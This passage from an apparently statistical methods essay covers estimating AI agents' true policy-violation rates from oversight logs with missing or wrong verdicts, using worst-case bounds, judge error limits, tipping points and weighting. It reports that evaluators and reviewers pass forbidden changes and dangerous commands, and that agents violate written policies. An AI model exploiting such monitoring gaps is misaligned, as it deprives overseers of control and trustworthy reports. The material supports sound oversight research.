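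When the calibration doesn't cover some actions, Ameur and colleagues recommend reporting a range. In their example, 20% of an agent's runs are of a kind for which nobody has measured the judge's error rates. The other 80% contribute 44.5 percentage points to the agent's success rate. The uncovered runs could all be failures or all be successes, so the overall rate is between 44.5% and 64.5%. The true rate is 52.5%. Applying the judge's error rates on short runs to every run gives 43.1%, which is below the range.

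The judge's verdicts on the uncovered runs might be guesses, so they don't affect the width of this range. If nobody knows how reliable the forced verdicts in the example log are, the worst-case range is the same as if those verdicts had been left blank.

Adding more judges doesn't solve this problem. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that without outside information about the judges' accuracy, any pattern of agreement between them is compatible with any true rate from 0% to 100%. Models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes, so even unanimous verdicts could be wrong.

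Outside information does not have to be exact. Chen and colleagues show that minimum values for sensitivity and specificity are enough to give a range:

(judged rate + minimum specificity − 1) ÷ minimum specificity ≤ true rate ≤ judged rate ÷ minimum sensitivity

Suppose the operator of the example log can show that the evaluator's sensitivity is at least 50% and its specificity at least 99.5%. A judged rate of 1.7% then implies a true rate between 1.2% and 3.4%. Both minimums must hold for the actual mix of actions in the log, so establishing them only on easy actions is not enough.

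### Judging compliance with a written policy

The studies above mostly measure whether an agent completed its task. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) also tested whether evaluators could tell if an agent had followed a policy. Four automatic evaluators judged 2,160 recorded conversations from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve airline and retail customers under written rules. Two people labelled 120 of the conversations, and Im weighted these labels to represent the whole set.

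The table shows how often each evaluator agreed with the human labels on policy compliance, and how many of 11 forbidden changes to customer data it passed, such as cancelling a booking against the policy.

| Evaluator | Agreement on compliance | Forbidden changes passed |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the expected final database | 65.3% | 0 of 11 |
| Model judge | 67.2% | 11 of 11 |
| Model judge with the policy text | 67.1% | 11 of 11 |
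| Check for unexpected or missing changes | 59.5% | 0 of 11 |
| Always answering "compliant" | 68.8% | 11 of 11 |

No evaluator beat a rule that calls every conversation compliant, though the uncertainty is wide enough that they may not be worse than it either. Agreement is also a poor measure of an evaluator's value, because an evaluator that approves everything scores well when most actions comply. In the example log, approving everything would give the right verdict on 97.1% of actions but find no violations. In Im's study, the two evaluators that caught every forbidden change had lower agreement than the two that caught none. The two that caught every change relied on the benchmark's record of what should have happened, which a deployed system often lacks.

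The model judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when Im asked it twice, but that consistency is not evidence of accuracy. The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, was also a small, older model. Without the policy text, the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol passed six of the 11 forbidden changes in the 120 labelled conversations. With the text, it caught all 11 but failed 40 of the 55 conversations that people considered correct in every respect. A compliance rate based on those verdicts would make the agent look far worse than it was.

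Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as compliance. Even after agreeing on a clearer definition, the two annotators, Im and a colleague, gave the same answer on only 74% of conversations. Their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Li describes a related case from an earlier version of the benchmark. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 9 points higher than GPT-4o with retail customers when scored by the state of the database, but 17.8 points lower when judged by GPT-6 Sol. Many of the judge's explanations cited a rule against calling a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule at least once in every conversation, but the benchmark's own scoring ignored it. An operator who cares about the rule might agree with the judge.

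### Approvals without evaluation

A person's approval also goes into the log as a verdict, even if the person approved by reflex. Anthropic calls the loss of attention caused by too many requests "approval fatigue". The 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts does not prove approval fatigue on its own, because careful reviewers would also approve nearly every action if almost all of them were harmless.

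Anthropic tested the explanation more directly in an experiment. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew that the study was evaluating them but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm.

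| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The human testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode's classifier stopped 89%. Of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, the testers stopped only six. If reviewers caught violations at the testers' 13.6% rate on the 10,000 hard actions in the example log, they would find 272 of the 2,000 violations. The reported violation rate would be 1.2%, with 100% coverage.

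Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain the drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start.

Anthropic was assessing its own product and published the results when it announced that auto mode would become the default. The testers also had none of their own code at risk in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than developers on real projects. The commands were clearly dangerous, which probably made them easier for the classifier to catch. It did much worse on the deliberately vague requests that Ji and colleagues used. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people approve dangerous commands without noticing them than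 that the classifier catches nine out of ten.

An operator can test its own reviewers in the same way, by occasionally replacing a harmless prompt with a dangerous-looking one that never runs. This measures how often the reviewers catch obvious dangers in their normal work. They probably catch a smaller share of violations that are harder to recognise.

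## Bounds and sensitivity analysis

An operator that lets its evaluator abstain can still count the actions nobody judged. An analyst can use that count to calculate the highest and lowest possible values of the true violation rate without guessing any individual verdict. The range is often wide, and narrowing it requires evidence beyond the verdicts in the log.

### Worst-case bounds

The economist Charles Manski introduced the method in 1989 with an example about homelessness, which Molinari (2020) describes in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*. Researchers interview a random sample of homeless people and want to know what share have a home six months later, but by then they can find only some of the sample. The missing people may have moved into homes or may still be homeless. Manski calculated the share twice, once as if none of the missing people had found a home and once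 as if all of them had.

For the example log, the two calculations are:

- If all 10,000 unevaluated actions complied, the agent committed only the 900 violations that oversight found, and the violation rate is 0.9%.
- If all 10,000 were violations, the agent committed 10,900, and the rate is 10.9%.

If the recorded verdicts are correct, the true violation rate is between 0.9% and 10.9%, and the true compliance rate is between 89.1% and 99.1%. These bounds hold regardless of why the other verdicts are missing.

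The general formula follows from the basic identity, true rate = f × E + (1 − f) × U. The log gives coverage (f) and the violation rate among evaluated actions (E). The rate among unevaluated actions (U) could be anything from 0 to 1, so

f × E ≤ true rate ≤ f × E + (1 − f)

The width of the range is 1 − f, the share of actions without a verdict. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, derives the same result for missing outcomes in general.

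The reported violation rate of 1.0% could be at most 0.1 percentage points too high, but up to 9.9 points too low. The possible error is lopsided whenever violations are rare, because unevaluated actions can't be much safer than evaluated actions that nearly always comply, but they can be far worse.

| | Routine | High-stakes | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible violation rate | 0.2% | 3.7% | 0.9% |
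| Highest possible violation rate | 2.7% | 43.7% | 10.9% |
| True violation rate | 0.2% | 13.5% | 2.9% |

For high-stakes actions, the range is 40 points wide. Statisticians have long complained about ranges this wide. Manski recounts that Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey suggested a similar worst-case calculation for surveys in 1954, and that Cochran later dismissed the resulting ranges as too wide to be useful. Manski thinks a wide range correctly describes what the data can establish, and that researchers should accept it rather than adopt an assumption they can't defend.

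Whether the range is useful depends on the operator's compliance target. The example log meets an 85% target even in the worst case and misses a 99.5% target even in the best case. Only targets between 89.1% and 99.1% need further evidence, though a realistic target may well be among them.

Bounds can also hide relevant information. *Instrumental Variables* (2014) points out that two datasets can give the same bounds on a treatment's effect, although only one contains clear evidence of an effect in some group of patients. It recommends reporting an estimate for that group alongside the bounds. Similarly, two logs could both have a range of 0.9% to 10.9%, but the range is much less worrying if a server outage left 10,000 ordinary actions unevaluated than if reviewers ran out of time for disputed transfers.

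If verdicts can also be wrong, the range has to be wider. An operator can apply the limits that Chen and colleagues derived for unreliable judges to the evaluated actions, then add the unevaluated ones. With a sensitivity of at least 50% and a specificity of at least 99.5%, a judged violation rate of 1.0% implies a true rate between 0.5% and 2.0% among the evaluated actions, and between 0.5% and 11.8% for the whole log. An operator with several judges can reduce the uncertainty from judge errors by recording which judge gave each verdict. When Chen and colleagues used three language models to label toxic text, recording which model gave each label roughly halved the width of the range compared with counting votes.

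### Sampling error

For the 100,000 actions in the log, both ends of the range from 0.9% to 10.9% come from exact counts and have no sampling error, so the range is not a confidence interval. The ends become estimates with sampling error only if the analyst treats the log as a sample of how the agent behaves in general, for example to predict next month's rate under the same conditions. A longer log makes both estimates more precise but doesn't bring them closer together, because the oversight system skips some of the additional actions too.

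In 2004, Imbens and Manski published a standard way to allow for both kinds of uncertainty, which extends each end of the range by a margin for sampling error. For a 95% interval, the margin is normally 1.96 standard errors. When the range is wide, 1.645 is enough, because the true rate can't be close to both ends at once, so only one end can cause the interval to miss it. For the example log, the standard errors are about 0.03 percentage points at the lower end and 0.10 at the upper end, so the interval runs from 0.85% to 11.06%.

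| Actions in the log | Worst-case range | Range with 95% margins |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9% to 10.9% | 0.41% to 12.52% |
| 100,000 | 0.9% to 10.9% | 0.85% to 11.06% |
| 10,000,000 | 0.9% to 10.9% | 0.90% to 10.92% |

These intervals contain the true rate of 2.9%, whereas none of the ordinary confidence intervals for the three logs did. Their margins treat actions as independent, but actions in the same session tend to resemble each other, so realistic margins would be larger. Even margins five times as large would add only about one percentage point in total to the range for the example log.

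*A Simple, Short, but Never-Empty Confidence Interval for Partially Identified Parameters* (2020) confirms that the Imbens–Manski method is valid for most bounds of this kind. An analyst who wants 95% confidence of covering the entire range, not just the true rate, needs larger margins. Using 1.96 standard errors at each end of the example log's range gives 0.84% to 11.09%. The Imbens–Manski method has technical conditions that can be hard to check. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) applies the method to missing data on reviewers and papers, and finds that two versions relying on different conditions give nearly identical intervals.

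### Assumptions that narrow the range

Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility" holds that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them become stronger. An analyst can therefore add assumptions one at a time, so readers can stop at the last one they accept. Each row of the table keeps the assumptions in the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Lowest violation rate | Highest violation rate |
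|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9% | 10.9% |
| Unevaluated actions are violations at least as often as evaluated ones | 1.0% | 10.9% |
| The same is true within each type of action | 1.4% | 10.9% |
| At most 5% of unevaluated routine actions are violations | 1.4% | 9.0% |
| At most 50% of unevaluated high-stakes actions are violations | 1.4% | 5.0% |

If unevaluated actions are violations at least as often as evaluated ones, at least 100 of them (1%) are violations, and the floor rises to 1.0%. This assumption is plausible if the evaluator mostly abstained on unclear actions, but not if the operator exempted file reads. The example log also supports it, because 80% of the unevaluated actions are high-stakes. The assumption would hold there even if unevaluated actions were violations only a fifth as often as evaluated actions of the same type.

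Making the same assumption within each type turns the earlier estimate of 500 hidden violations into a minimum and raises the lower bound to 1.4%. The mix of types no longer supports the assumption, so the operator needs evidence that within a type, such as transfers, the actions without verdicts were at least as suspicious as the rest. Reviewers' notes on how difficult each case looked when it arrived could provide this evidence.

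The two caps lower the ceiling to 5.0%. Among the unevaluated actions, they allow at most 100 violations in the 2,000 routine ones and 4,000 in the 8,000 high-stakes ones. Adding the 900 violations already found gives a maximum of 5,000. The high-stakes cap lowers the ceiling by 4 percentage points and the routine cap by 1.9.

Technical controls can justify a cap on routine violations. For example, if the agent's credentials only allow it to read public files, it can't have leaked or deleted anything through those calls. Finding no violations among 60 randomly chosen actions would also support an upper limit of about 5% on the violation rate. For high-stakes actions, the operator could compare the log with independent records, such as approved invoices and change requests. If 4,000 of the 8,000 unevaluated actions match an approval that shows they complied, at most 4,000 can be violations.

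These assumptions are all true of the example log, where 2% of the unevaluated routine actions and 24.5% of the unevaluated high-stakes actions are violations. A false assumption can produce bounds that exclude the true rate. If the operator had assumed that at most 10% of the unevaluated high-stakes actions were violations, the upper bound would have been 1.8%, below the true rate of 2.9%, and the operator could not have detected the mistake from the log.

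### Evaluators with different coverage

An operator can sometimes narrow the range by comparing evaluators that leave different actions without verdicts. Manski gives the example of three clinicians whose patients have the same chance of survival. Some outcomes are missing, so the bounds on that chance are 40% to 70% for one clinician's patients, 20% to 60% for another's and 50% to 100% for the third's. Only values from 50% to 60% fit all three.

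An operator could divide high-stakes actions at random between two review teams. Suppose one team judges 80% of its actions and finds violations in 8% of all the actions it receives, so the true violation rate is between 8% and 28%. The other judges 60% and finds violations in 12%, for a range of 12% to 52%. Random division gives both teams about the same true rate, which must therefore be between 12% and 28%. If the two ranges did not overlap, either the division was not random or some of the teams' verdicts were wrong.

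Little, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Troxel (2019), in *University of Pennsylvania 11th annual conference on statistical issues in clinical trials*, describe a survey with this kind of variation. Researchers in Zambia visited 7,164 households to estimate HIV prevalence among men, and 5,145 provided a specimen. Of those tested, 12.2% had HIV. The worst-case range for all the households is about 9% to 37%. Some interviewers persuaded many more people to take the test than others did, and the researchers had assigned interviewers at random. An analysis that used these differences estimated prevalence at 21.1%, with a 95% interval from 16.2% to 25.9%.

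The method requires that the evaluator's identity affects only whether there is a verdict, not whether the action complied. This assumption is reasonable when evaluators review actions afterward. It fails if an evaluator can block actions as they happen, because the agent may then behave differently under different evaluators.

### Agents that take no action

Some benchmarks publish ranges that look like worst-case bounds but have a different cause. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) presents EconSafeBench, a set of 828 cases in which agents make decisions such as setting wages, quoting prices and recommending investments. Each case ends in a compliant action, a violation or no action. Ling and colleagues exclude cases with no action from the main violation rate and report the share of those cases separately.

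GLM-5 often took no action, so its violation rate was also recalculated in two other ways for the groups of cases where it did so most often. The table shows three of those groups.

| Cases | No action counted as compliant | No action left out | No action counted as a violation | Share with no action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market making: leaving out required disclosures | 6% | 33% | 94% | 92% |
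| Hiring: paying below the minimum wage at the user's request | 17% | 57% | 88% | 71% |
| Online platform: hiding a fee at the user's request | 6% | 11% | 50% | 44% |

In the market-making cases, the agent must produce a document, such as a price forecast, that includes certain disclosures, and nobody asks it to leave any out. Its violation rate is 6%, 33% or 94%, depending on the scoring rule. The figures in this row are slightly inconsistent. The gap between the lowest and highest rates should equal the share of cases with no action, which is 92%, but it is 88 points. The other two rows add up.

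In these cases the agent declined to act, so no facts are missing, and the three rates measure different things. The lowest is the share of all cases that end in a violation, the middle is the share of executed actions that are violations, and the highest is the share of all cases without a compliant action. An operator worried about harm might choose the lowest rate, while one that needs a compliant forecast might choose the highest.

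The ICH guideline requires a trial's definitions to cover a patient's decision to stop taking a drug, and treats only withdrawal from the trial as a cause of missing data. It reserves the term "sensitivity analysis" for calculations that change the assumptions while measuring the same quantity. Ling and colleagues call their comparison a sensitivity analysis, but it doesn't meet that definition because it measures three different quantities.

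Ling and colleagues say that their qualitative conclusions hold under all three scoring rules. That may be true of the benchmark as a whole, but in the market-making group the 33% is based on only the cases where the agent acted, about one in twelve. If a log contains both declined and unevaluated actions, the analyst should decide how to score the declined ones before calculating bounds for the unevaluated ones.

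### Two forms of sensitivity analysis

Bounds give only the extremes. A sensitivity analysis recalculates the rate under a series of assumptions between those extremes, so readers can see how quickly the result changes. The US National Research Council's *The Prevention and Treatment of Missing Data in Clinical Trials* (2010) describes two standard forms, both of which apply to oversight logs.

The **pattern-mixture** form treats the log as a mixture of evaluated and unevaluated actions and assumes a difference between their violation rates. In its simplest version,

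U = E + Δ

The analyst chooses a value for Δ and puts the resulting U into the basic identity. If Δ is zero, the verdicts are missing at random. Each percentage point added to Δ raises the example log's violation rate by 0.1 points.

A fixed difference can produce impossible rates below 0% or above 100%. For yes-or-no outcomes, the National Research Council suggests shifting the odds instead. The odds of a violation are the violation rate divided by the compliance rate, so a rate of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25. The assumption becomes

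odds among unevaluated actions = r × odds among evaluated actions

where r is the odds ratio. The table applies the same r separately to routine and high-stakes actions in the example log.

| Odds ratio (r) | Violation rate, unevaluated routine | Violation rate, unevaluated high-stakes | Violation rate, whole log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 6.2% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 11.7% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.6% | 16.5% | 2.2% |
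| 5 | 1.0% | 24.8% | 2.9% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 39.8% | 4.1% |

An odds ratio of 5 comes close to the truth, although it gives too few routine violations and slightly too many high-stakes ones.

The **selection** form makes an assumption about how compliance affects the chance of a verdict. If violating high-stakes actions have a 40% chance of receiving a verdict, then the 744 violations that oversight found are 40% of the total, so the total is 1,860. The earlier figures of 496 and 1,960 hidden high-stakes violations correspond to chances of 60% and 27.5%.

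For yes-or-no outcomes within one type of action, the two forms are equivalent. Among high-stakes actions in the example log, the odds of being a violation are 4.9 times as high for unevaluated actions as for evaluated ones. The odds of lacking a verdict are also 4.9 times as high for violations as for compliant actions. Both ratios come from the same four counts:

(1,960 × 11,256) ÷ (744 × 6,040) = 4.9

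The numerator multiplies the unevaluated violations by the evaluated compliant actions, and the denominator multiplies the evaluated violations by the unevaluated compliant actions.

An analyst can choose the form that fits the available evidence. Past investigations of unevaluated actions suit the pattern-mixture form because they give information about the violation rate among those actions. Tests with planted violations suit the selection form because they measure how often the evaluator gives a verdict on a violation, if the planted cases resemble real ones. Roderick Little, in the discussion he published with colleagues, prefers the pattern-mixture form because selection models are harder to explain to non-statisticians.

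Analysts cannot estimate Δ, r or the chance of a verdict on a violation from the log's counts alone. Some fit selection models to estimate how the chance of a verdict depends on whether an action is a violation, but these models need further assumptions. The National Research Council stresses that assumptions about missing outcomes need support from knowledge of the subject and that readers should be able to understand them. For example, an engineer who knows the evaluator can dispute the assumption that violations are half as likely as compliant actions to get a verdict.

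Comparing two agents requires an assumption about what share of each agent's unevaluated actions are violations. Of the two agents compared earlier, one had a reported violation rate of 1.0% at 90% coverage and the other had 2.0% at 99%. If this share is the same for both, the agent with the lower reported rate has the higher overall violation rate whenever the share is above 12%. The share may also differ between the agents, so the National Research Council recommends repeating such comparisons over a range of pairs of values.

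### The tipping point

A tipping point is the assumption at which a conclusion changes. The analyst calculates how bad the unevaluated actions would have to be to reverse the conclusion, and readers can then judge whether that is plausible.

Suppose the operator of the example log has a target of 98% compliance. The reported rate of 99.0% meets it with a point to spare. A 98% rate allows 2,000 violations in 100,000 actions, and oversight has already found 900. The remaining 1,100 are 11% of the 10,000 unevaluated actions, so the operator misses the target if more than 11% of them are violations. The general formula is

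tipping point = (allowed violation rate − f × E) ÷ (1 − f)

In the example log, 20% of unevaluated actions are violations, so the true compliance rate of 97.1% is below the target.

Most of the unevaluated actions are high-stakes, and 6.2% of evaluated high-stakes actions are violations, so 11% leaves less margin than the 1% violation rate among all evaluated actions suggests. If unevaluated routine actions have the same violation rate as evaluated ones, the operator misses the target once 13.7% of unevaluated high-stakes actions are violations. That is only 2.2 times the rate among evaluated high-stakes actions, and selective skipping could easily cause a difference that large.

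Higher coverage can guarantee that the operator meets the target, without any assumption about the unevaluated actions. With the same reported rate of 99.0%, the tipping point is 51% at 98% coverage and just over 100% at 99% coverage. At 99% coverage, the operator would meet the target even if every unevaluated action were a violation.

### A drug trial with missing patients

Drug companies and regulators use tipping points to decide whether missing patients could overturn a trial's result. One trial compared two doses of rivaroxaban, which prevents blood clots, with a placebo in about 15,000 patients with acute coronary syndrome, a group of conditions that includes heart attacks. According to Little and colleagues, the rate of cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks and strokes on rivaroxaban was 0.84 times the rate on placebo, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 0.96.

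MDedge's *Rivaroxaban's ACS Claim Faces Data Quality Hurdle* reports that 2,402 patients (15.5%) left the rivaroxaban trial early, and that more than 1,000 patients were not known to be alive or dead when it ended. Thomas Marciniak, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), pointed out that about 12% had incomplete follow-up, while the event rates on rivaroxaban and placebo typically differed by only 1 to 1.5 percentage points. Sanjay Kaul told CardioExchange that the gaps could favour the drug, since patients who left because rivaroxaban made them bleed might also have been at higher risk of the heart attacks and strokes that the trial was counting.

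Little and other statisticians calculated how much worse the missing patients would have to do for the benefit to lose statistical significance:

1. They estimated each missing patient's risk when the patient left, assuming that leaving was unrelated to future events.
2. They increased this risk by a chosen percentage for patients on rivaroxaban but not for those on placebo.
3. They simulated the events that might have followed and recalculated the result.
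4. They repeated this with larger increases until the benefit was no longer statistically significant.

The tipping point was a 160% increase in risk over the original estimate when the analysis covered all events until the end of the trial. When it covered only events within a month of a patient leaving, the tipping point was 2,300%. The second figure is higher because the shorter period left much less data missing, so it is not stronger evidence of a benefit over the whole trial.

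An operator could get a similarly reassuring figure by reporting compliance for only some kinds of action. In the example log, compliance for routine actions would fall below 98% only if more than 72% of the unevaluated routine actions were violations. For the whole log, that threshold is 11%. The 72% threshold does not apply to the deletions and transfers that the operator has left out.

Investigators also tried to find out whether the missing patients were alive. *The treatment of missing data in a large cardiovascular clinical outcomes study* reports that the additional information had little effect on the conclusions and that the trial's findings were robust. Pink Sheet's *ATLAS Trial Design Blamed For Missing Data On Xarelto ACS Use* (2012) adds that this information slightly weakened the results for deaths from all causes. Some of the FDA's advisers suspected that the trial's consent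 and follow-up procedures had contributed to the missing data.

One FDA reviewer recommended approval despite the missing data, while another, Marciniak, argued that nobody could be confident in the benefits. RPM Report's *TMI from TIMI* refers to more than one "complete response" (a letter declining to approve an application in its current form) for rivaroxaban in these patients. Missing data may not have been the only reason, since the drug also caused more serious bleeding. The tipping points showed how large a difference in risk would matter, but reviewers still had to judge whether such a difference was likely.

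### Choosing the range in advance

Analysts can make a sensitivity analysis support almost any conclusion by choosing a convenient range of assumptions. In the example log, suppose an analyst assumes that at most 5% of unevaluated routine actions are violations. Whether compliance is certain to meet the 98% target then depends on the cap assumed for high-stakes violations. With a cap of 10%, the lowest possible compliance rate is 98.2%. With a cap of 15%, it is 97.8%. An analyst who tries both caps can publish only the result that meets the target and describe it as cautious.

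Clinical-trial rules require investigators to plan the analysis before they see the results. ICH calls for a main analysis specified in enough detail for a third party to replicate it exactly. ECRIN, a European network for clinical research, notes that the protocol and analysis plan must also include at least one sensitivity analysis that estimates the same quantity under plausible alternative assumptions. An operator can similarly write down the caps, the evidence for them and the target before the reporting period begins.

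Setting the caps in advance is less effective for a log than for a trial. A trial usually happens once, but an operator may publish a compliance rate every month. If coverage and the number of detected violations barely change, the operator can predict which caps will produce a pass and write those into next month's plan. Someone without a stake in the result could set the caps instead, and the operator could publish the worst-case bounds and the tipping point alongside the narrower range. The worst-case bounds and tipping point don't depend on the caps, so a reader who rejects a 10% limit on high-stakes violations can still see that the operator misses the target if 11% of all unevaluated actions are violations.

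If the operator learns during the month that an assumption is wrong, for example because a new tool produces transfers that no evaluator can judge, keeping the old caps would be a mistake. The operator can calculate the rate under both the original and the revised caps and explain the change, so that readers can tell whether new evidence or an unwelcome result prompted it.

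## Weighting, imputation and selection models

The worst-case range for the example log, 0.9% to 10.9%, is too wide for many decisions, so analysts often use a log's recorded features to estimate a single corrected rate. Weighting and imputation assume that verdicts are missing at random, meaning that skipped actions are no more likely to be violations than judged actions with the same recorded features. Selection models drop that assumption but need others that are also hard to check.

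### Inverse-probability weighting

In inverse-probability weighting, each evaluated action stands for itself and for similar actions that the evaluator skipped. For the example log, the calculation has four steps:

1. Estimate the chance of a verdict for each type of action. It is 97.5% for routine actions and 60% for high-stakes ones.
2. Give each evaluated action a weight of 1 divided by that chance, which is 1.026 for routine actions and 1.667 for high-stakes ones. Three evaluated high-stakes actions therefore stand for five.
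3. Add up the weights of the violations. The 156 routine violations become 160, and the 744 high-stakes violations become 1,240.
4. Divide the total of 1,400 by 100,000 actions, which gives a violation rate of 1.4%.

Weighting by action type closes about a fifth of the gap between the reported rate of 1.0% and the true rate of 2.9%. The rest of the gap comes from differences between skipped and judged actions of the same type, which weighting by type alone can't correct.

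The estimate could be much better if the operator had also recorded whether the purpose of each high-stakes action was clear, and if the evaluator mostly abstained when it wasn't.

| High-stakes actions | Clear purpose | Unclear purpose |
|---|---|---|
| All actions | 10,400 | 9,600 |
| Evaluated | 9,900 | 2,100 |
| Violations found | 198 | 546 |
| Weight | 1.05 | 4.57 |
| Estimated violations | 208 | 2,496 |

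The estimate for high-stakes actions is now 2,704 violations, which is the true number, and the rate for the whole log is 2.9%. This works because, in this version of the example, skipped and judged actions with equally clear purposes are equally likely to be violations.

How much a log needs to record depends on what information the evaluator used to decide whether to abstain. *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) studies how accurate a classifier would be if it could not abstain. They note that a classifier tested on new data cannot see the correct labels, so its decision to abstain can depend only on the input and on chance. An analyst who has the same inputs can therefore treat the classifier's missing predictions as missing at random.

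When a classifier abstains, only its guess at a known answer is missing, whereas an oversight log lacks the verdict on the agent itself. Similar reasoning still applies if an evaluator's abstentions depend only on the text it received and the analyst has that text. It fails if the log keeps only the type of action, or if a human reviewer skips a case because of something a colleague mentioned.

### Imputation

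In imputation, the analyst uses the evaluated actions to predict how likely each skipped action is to be a violation. In the example log, the predictions are 0.2% for routine actions and 6.2% for high-stakes ones, which add up to the earlier estimate of 500 hidden violations. Adding the 900 that oversight found gives 1,400, the same total as weighting.

The two methods agree exactly here because both use only the type of action. With dozens of features, the analyst needs a statistical model, and the answers can differ. For weighting, the analyst models which actions get verdicts, and for imputation, which actions are violations. Imputation is riskier when the skipped actions look very different from the judged ones, because the model must extrapolate.

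An analyst should not replace each blank with its most likely verdict. Every skipped action in the example is more likely to comply than not, so this would mark all 10,000 as compliant and give a violation rate of 0.9%, lower than the reported rate. Filling in each blank only once, even by a random draw, also makes the result look too precise, because later calculations treat the guesses as real verdicts. Multiple imputation avoids this. It draws verdicts at random using the predicted probabilities, repeats the whole process perhaps 20 times, and includes the variation between repetitions in the confidence interval.

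### The doubly robust combination

An analyst can combine the two models so that the estimate is right if either one is. Let R = 1 if an action has a verdict and V = 1 if it is a violation. Let π(X) be the estimated chance of a verdict for an action with features X, and m(X) the predicted chance of a violation. The estimate is the average, over all actions in the log, of

m(X) + (R ÷ π(X)) × (V − m(X))

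The first term is the prediction. The second is the prediction error on the evaluated actions, weighted to represent the whole log.

Suppose the analyst wrongly predicts that 2% of the 20,000 high-stakes actions are violations, or 400 in total. For the 12,000 evaluated actions, this predicts 240 violations, but the evaluator found 744, so the prediction is 504 too low. Multiplying this error by the correct weight of 1.667 gives 840, and adding that to the predicted 400 gives an estimate of 1,240. If the analyst instead predicts the correct rate of 6.2%, the error among evaluated actions is zero, so a wrong weight doesn't change the estimate.

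| Estimated high-stakes violations | Prediction right (6.2%) | Prediction wrong (2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight right (1.667) | 1,240 | 1,240 |
| Weight wrong (1.25) | 1,240 | 1,030 |

Three of the four results match the earlier estimate, but all four are far below the true figure of 2,704. Double robustness protects against a badly built model of the recorded features, but not against bias that arises when compliance still affects the chance of a verdict after the analyst has accounted for those features.

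It can also backfire when both models are wrong. Kang and Schafer (2008), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, simulated datasets in which half the values were missing at random. The true average was 210, but the recorded values averaged about 200. They gave the analyst distorted versions of the relevant features, so the obvious models were slightly wrong but passed the usual checks. The table shows the root mean squared error over 1,000 samples of 1,000 cases.

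| Method | Models right | Models slightly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting | 1.81 | 12.10 |
| Prediction | 1.17 | 1.72 |
| Doubly robust | 1.17 | 157.21 |

When the models were slightly wrong, the doubly robust estimate was by far the worst. Weighting did worse than making no correction, which would have been off by about 10. A few enormous weights caused most of the error. The median errors were much smaller (2.80 for weighting, 1.15 for prediction and 5.32 for the doubly robust method), but the methods ranked in the same order.

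Kang and Schafer advise against deleting the cases with the largest weights, because those cases most resemble the missing ones. Grouping cases into five classes by their estimated chance of being recorded is safer. In the same test with a slightly wrong model, this cut the error of weighting from 12.10 to 3.19. They also report that other ways of combining the two models did better than the standard formula, but note that one simulation can't represent every problem.

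More flexible models can help. Choe and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated comparisons of two classifiers that abstained on difficult inputs. The classifiers were 86% and 81% accurate on the inputs they answered, but would have been 86% and 74% accurate without abstentions. The doubly robust 95% intervals contained the true difference about 95% of the time when machine-learning methods were used for both of the models underlying the intervals, but essentially never with simple linear models.

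Similar estimators use human labels to correct for errors by model judges. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) derive them in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* for cases where people label a randomly chosen subset of items, so the missing-at-random assumption holds by design.

### Kinds of action that never get a verdict

Weighting requires every kind of action to have some chance of a verdict, a condition statisticians call positivity. Suppose 3,000 of the high-stakes actions used a new payment tool that the evaluator could not judge. Their chance of a verdict is zero, so their weight would be 1 ÷ 0, which is undefined, and no evaluated action can represent them.

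The analyst could merge these actions with the other high-stakes ones, which gives the earlier estimate of 1,400 violations. But this assumes that payments through an unfamiliar tool are as safe as the actions the evaluator could judge. A model that predicts violations makes a similar assumption less visibly, because it produces an estimate for the new tool even though it was fitted without any verdicts on that tool.

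A more defensible calculation keeps the new tool separate. Weighting the other 17,000 high-stakes actions gives 1,054 violations, and the routine actions add 160. The new tool could have produced anywhere from 0 to 3,000 violations, so the rate for the whole log is between 1.2% and 4.2%. This range contains the true rate of 2.9%, but such a range isn't guaranteed to, because the calculation still assumes that the other verdicts are missing at random.

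A tiny chance of a verdict is almost as bad for weighting as no chance. If the evaluator had judged five of the 3,000 payments, each would have a weight of 600, and one violation among them would add 0.6 percentage points to the estimated rate for the whole log.

Evaluators that abstain by a fixed rule, such as whenever their confidence is below 80%, routinely create this problem. Choe and colleagues show that no method can recover a classifier's overall accuracy in this case without further assumptions, because the classifier could be arbitrarily bad on the inputs it always skips. They suggest that safety-critical uses may need a policy requiring classifiers to answer a small share of every kind of input.

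The method gave a correct answer in one test with fixed thresholds. Two versions of an image classifier made the same underlying predictions but abstained at different confidence levels. The interval for the difference in their scores, −0.005 to 0.018, contained the true value of zero. The researchers could confirm this only because they could see the predictions withheld when the classifiers abstained.

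### Heckman's selection model

In 1979, the economist James Heckman published a model for outcomes that are missing for unrecorded reasons. It has one equation for whether an outcome is recorded and another for the outcome itself. For an oversight log, the outcome might be the amount of money an action put at risk:

s* = Xγ + Zδ + u, with a verdict if s* > 0

y = Xβ + ε, recorded only if there is a verdict

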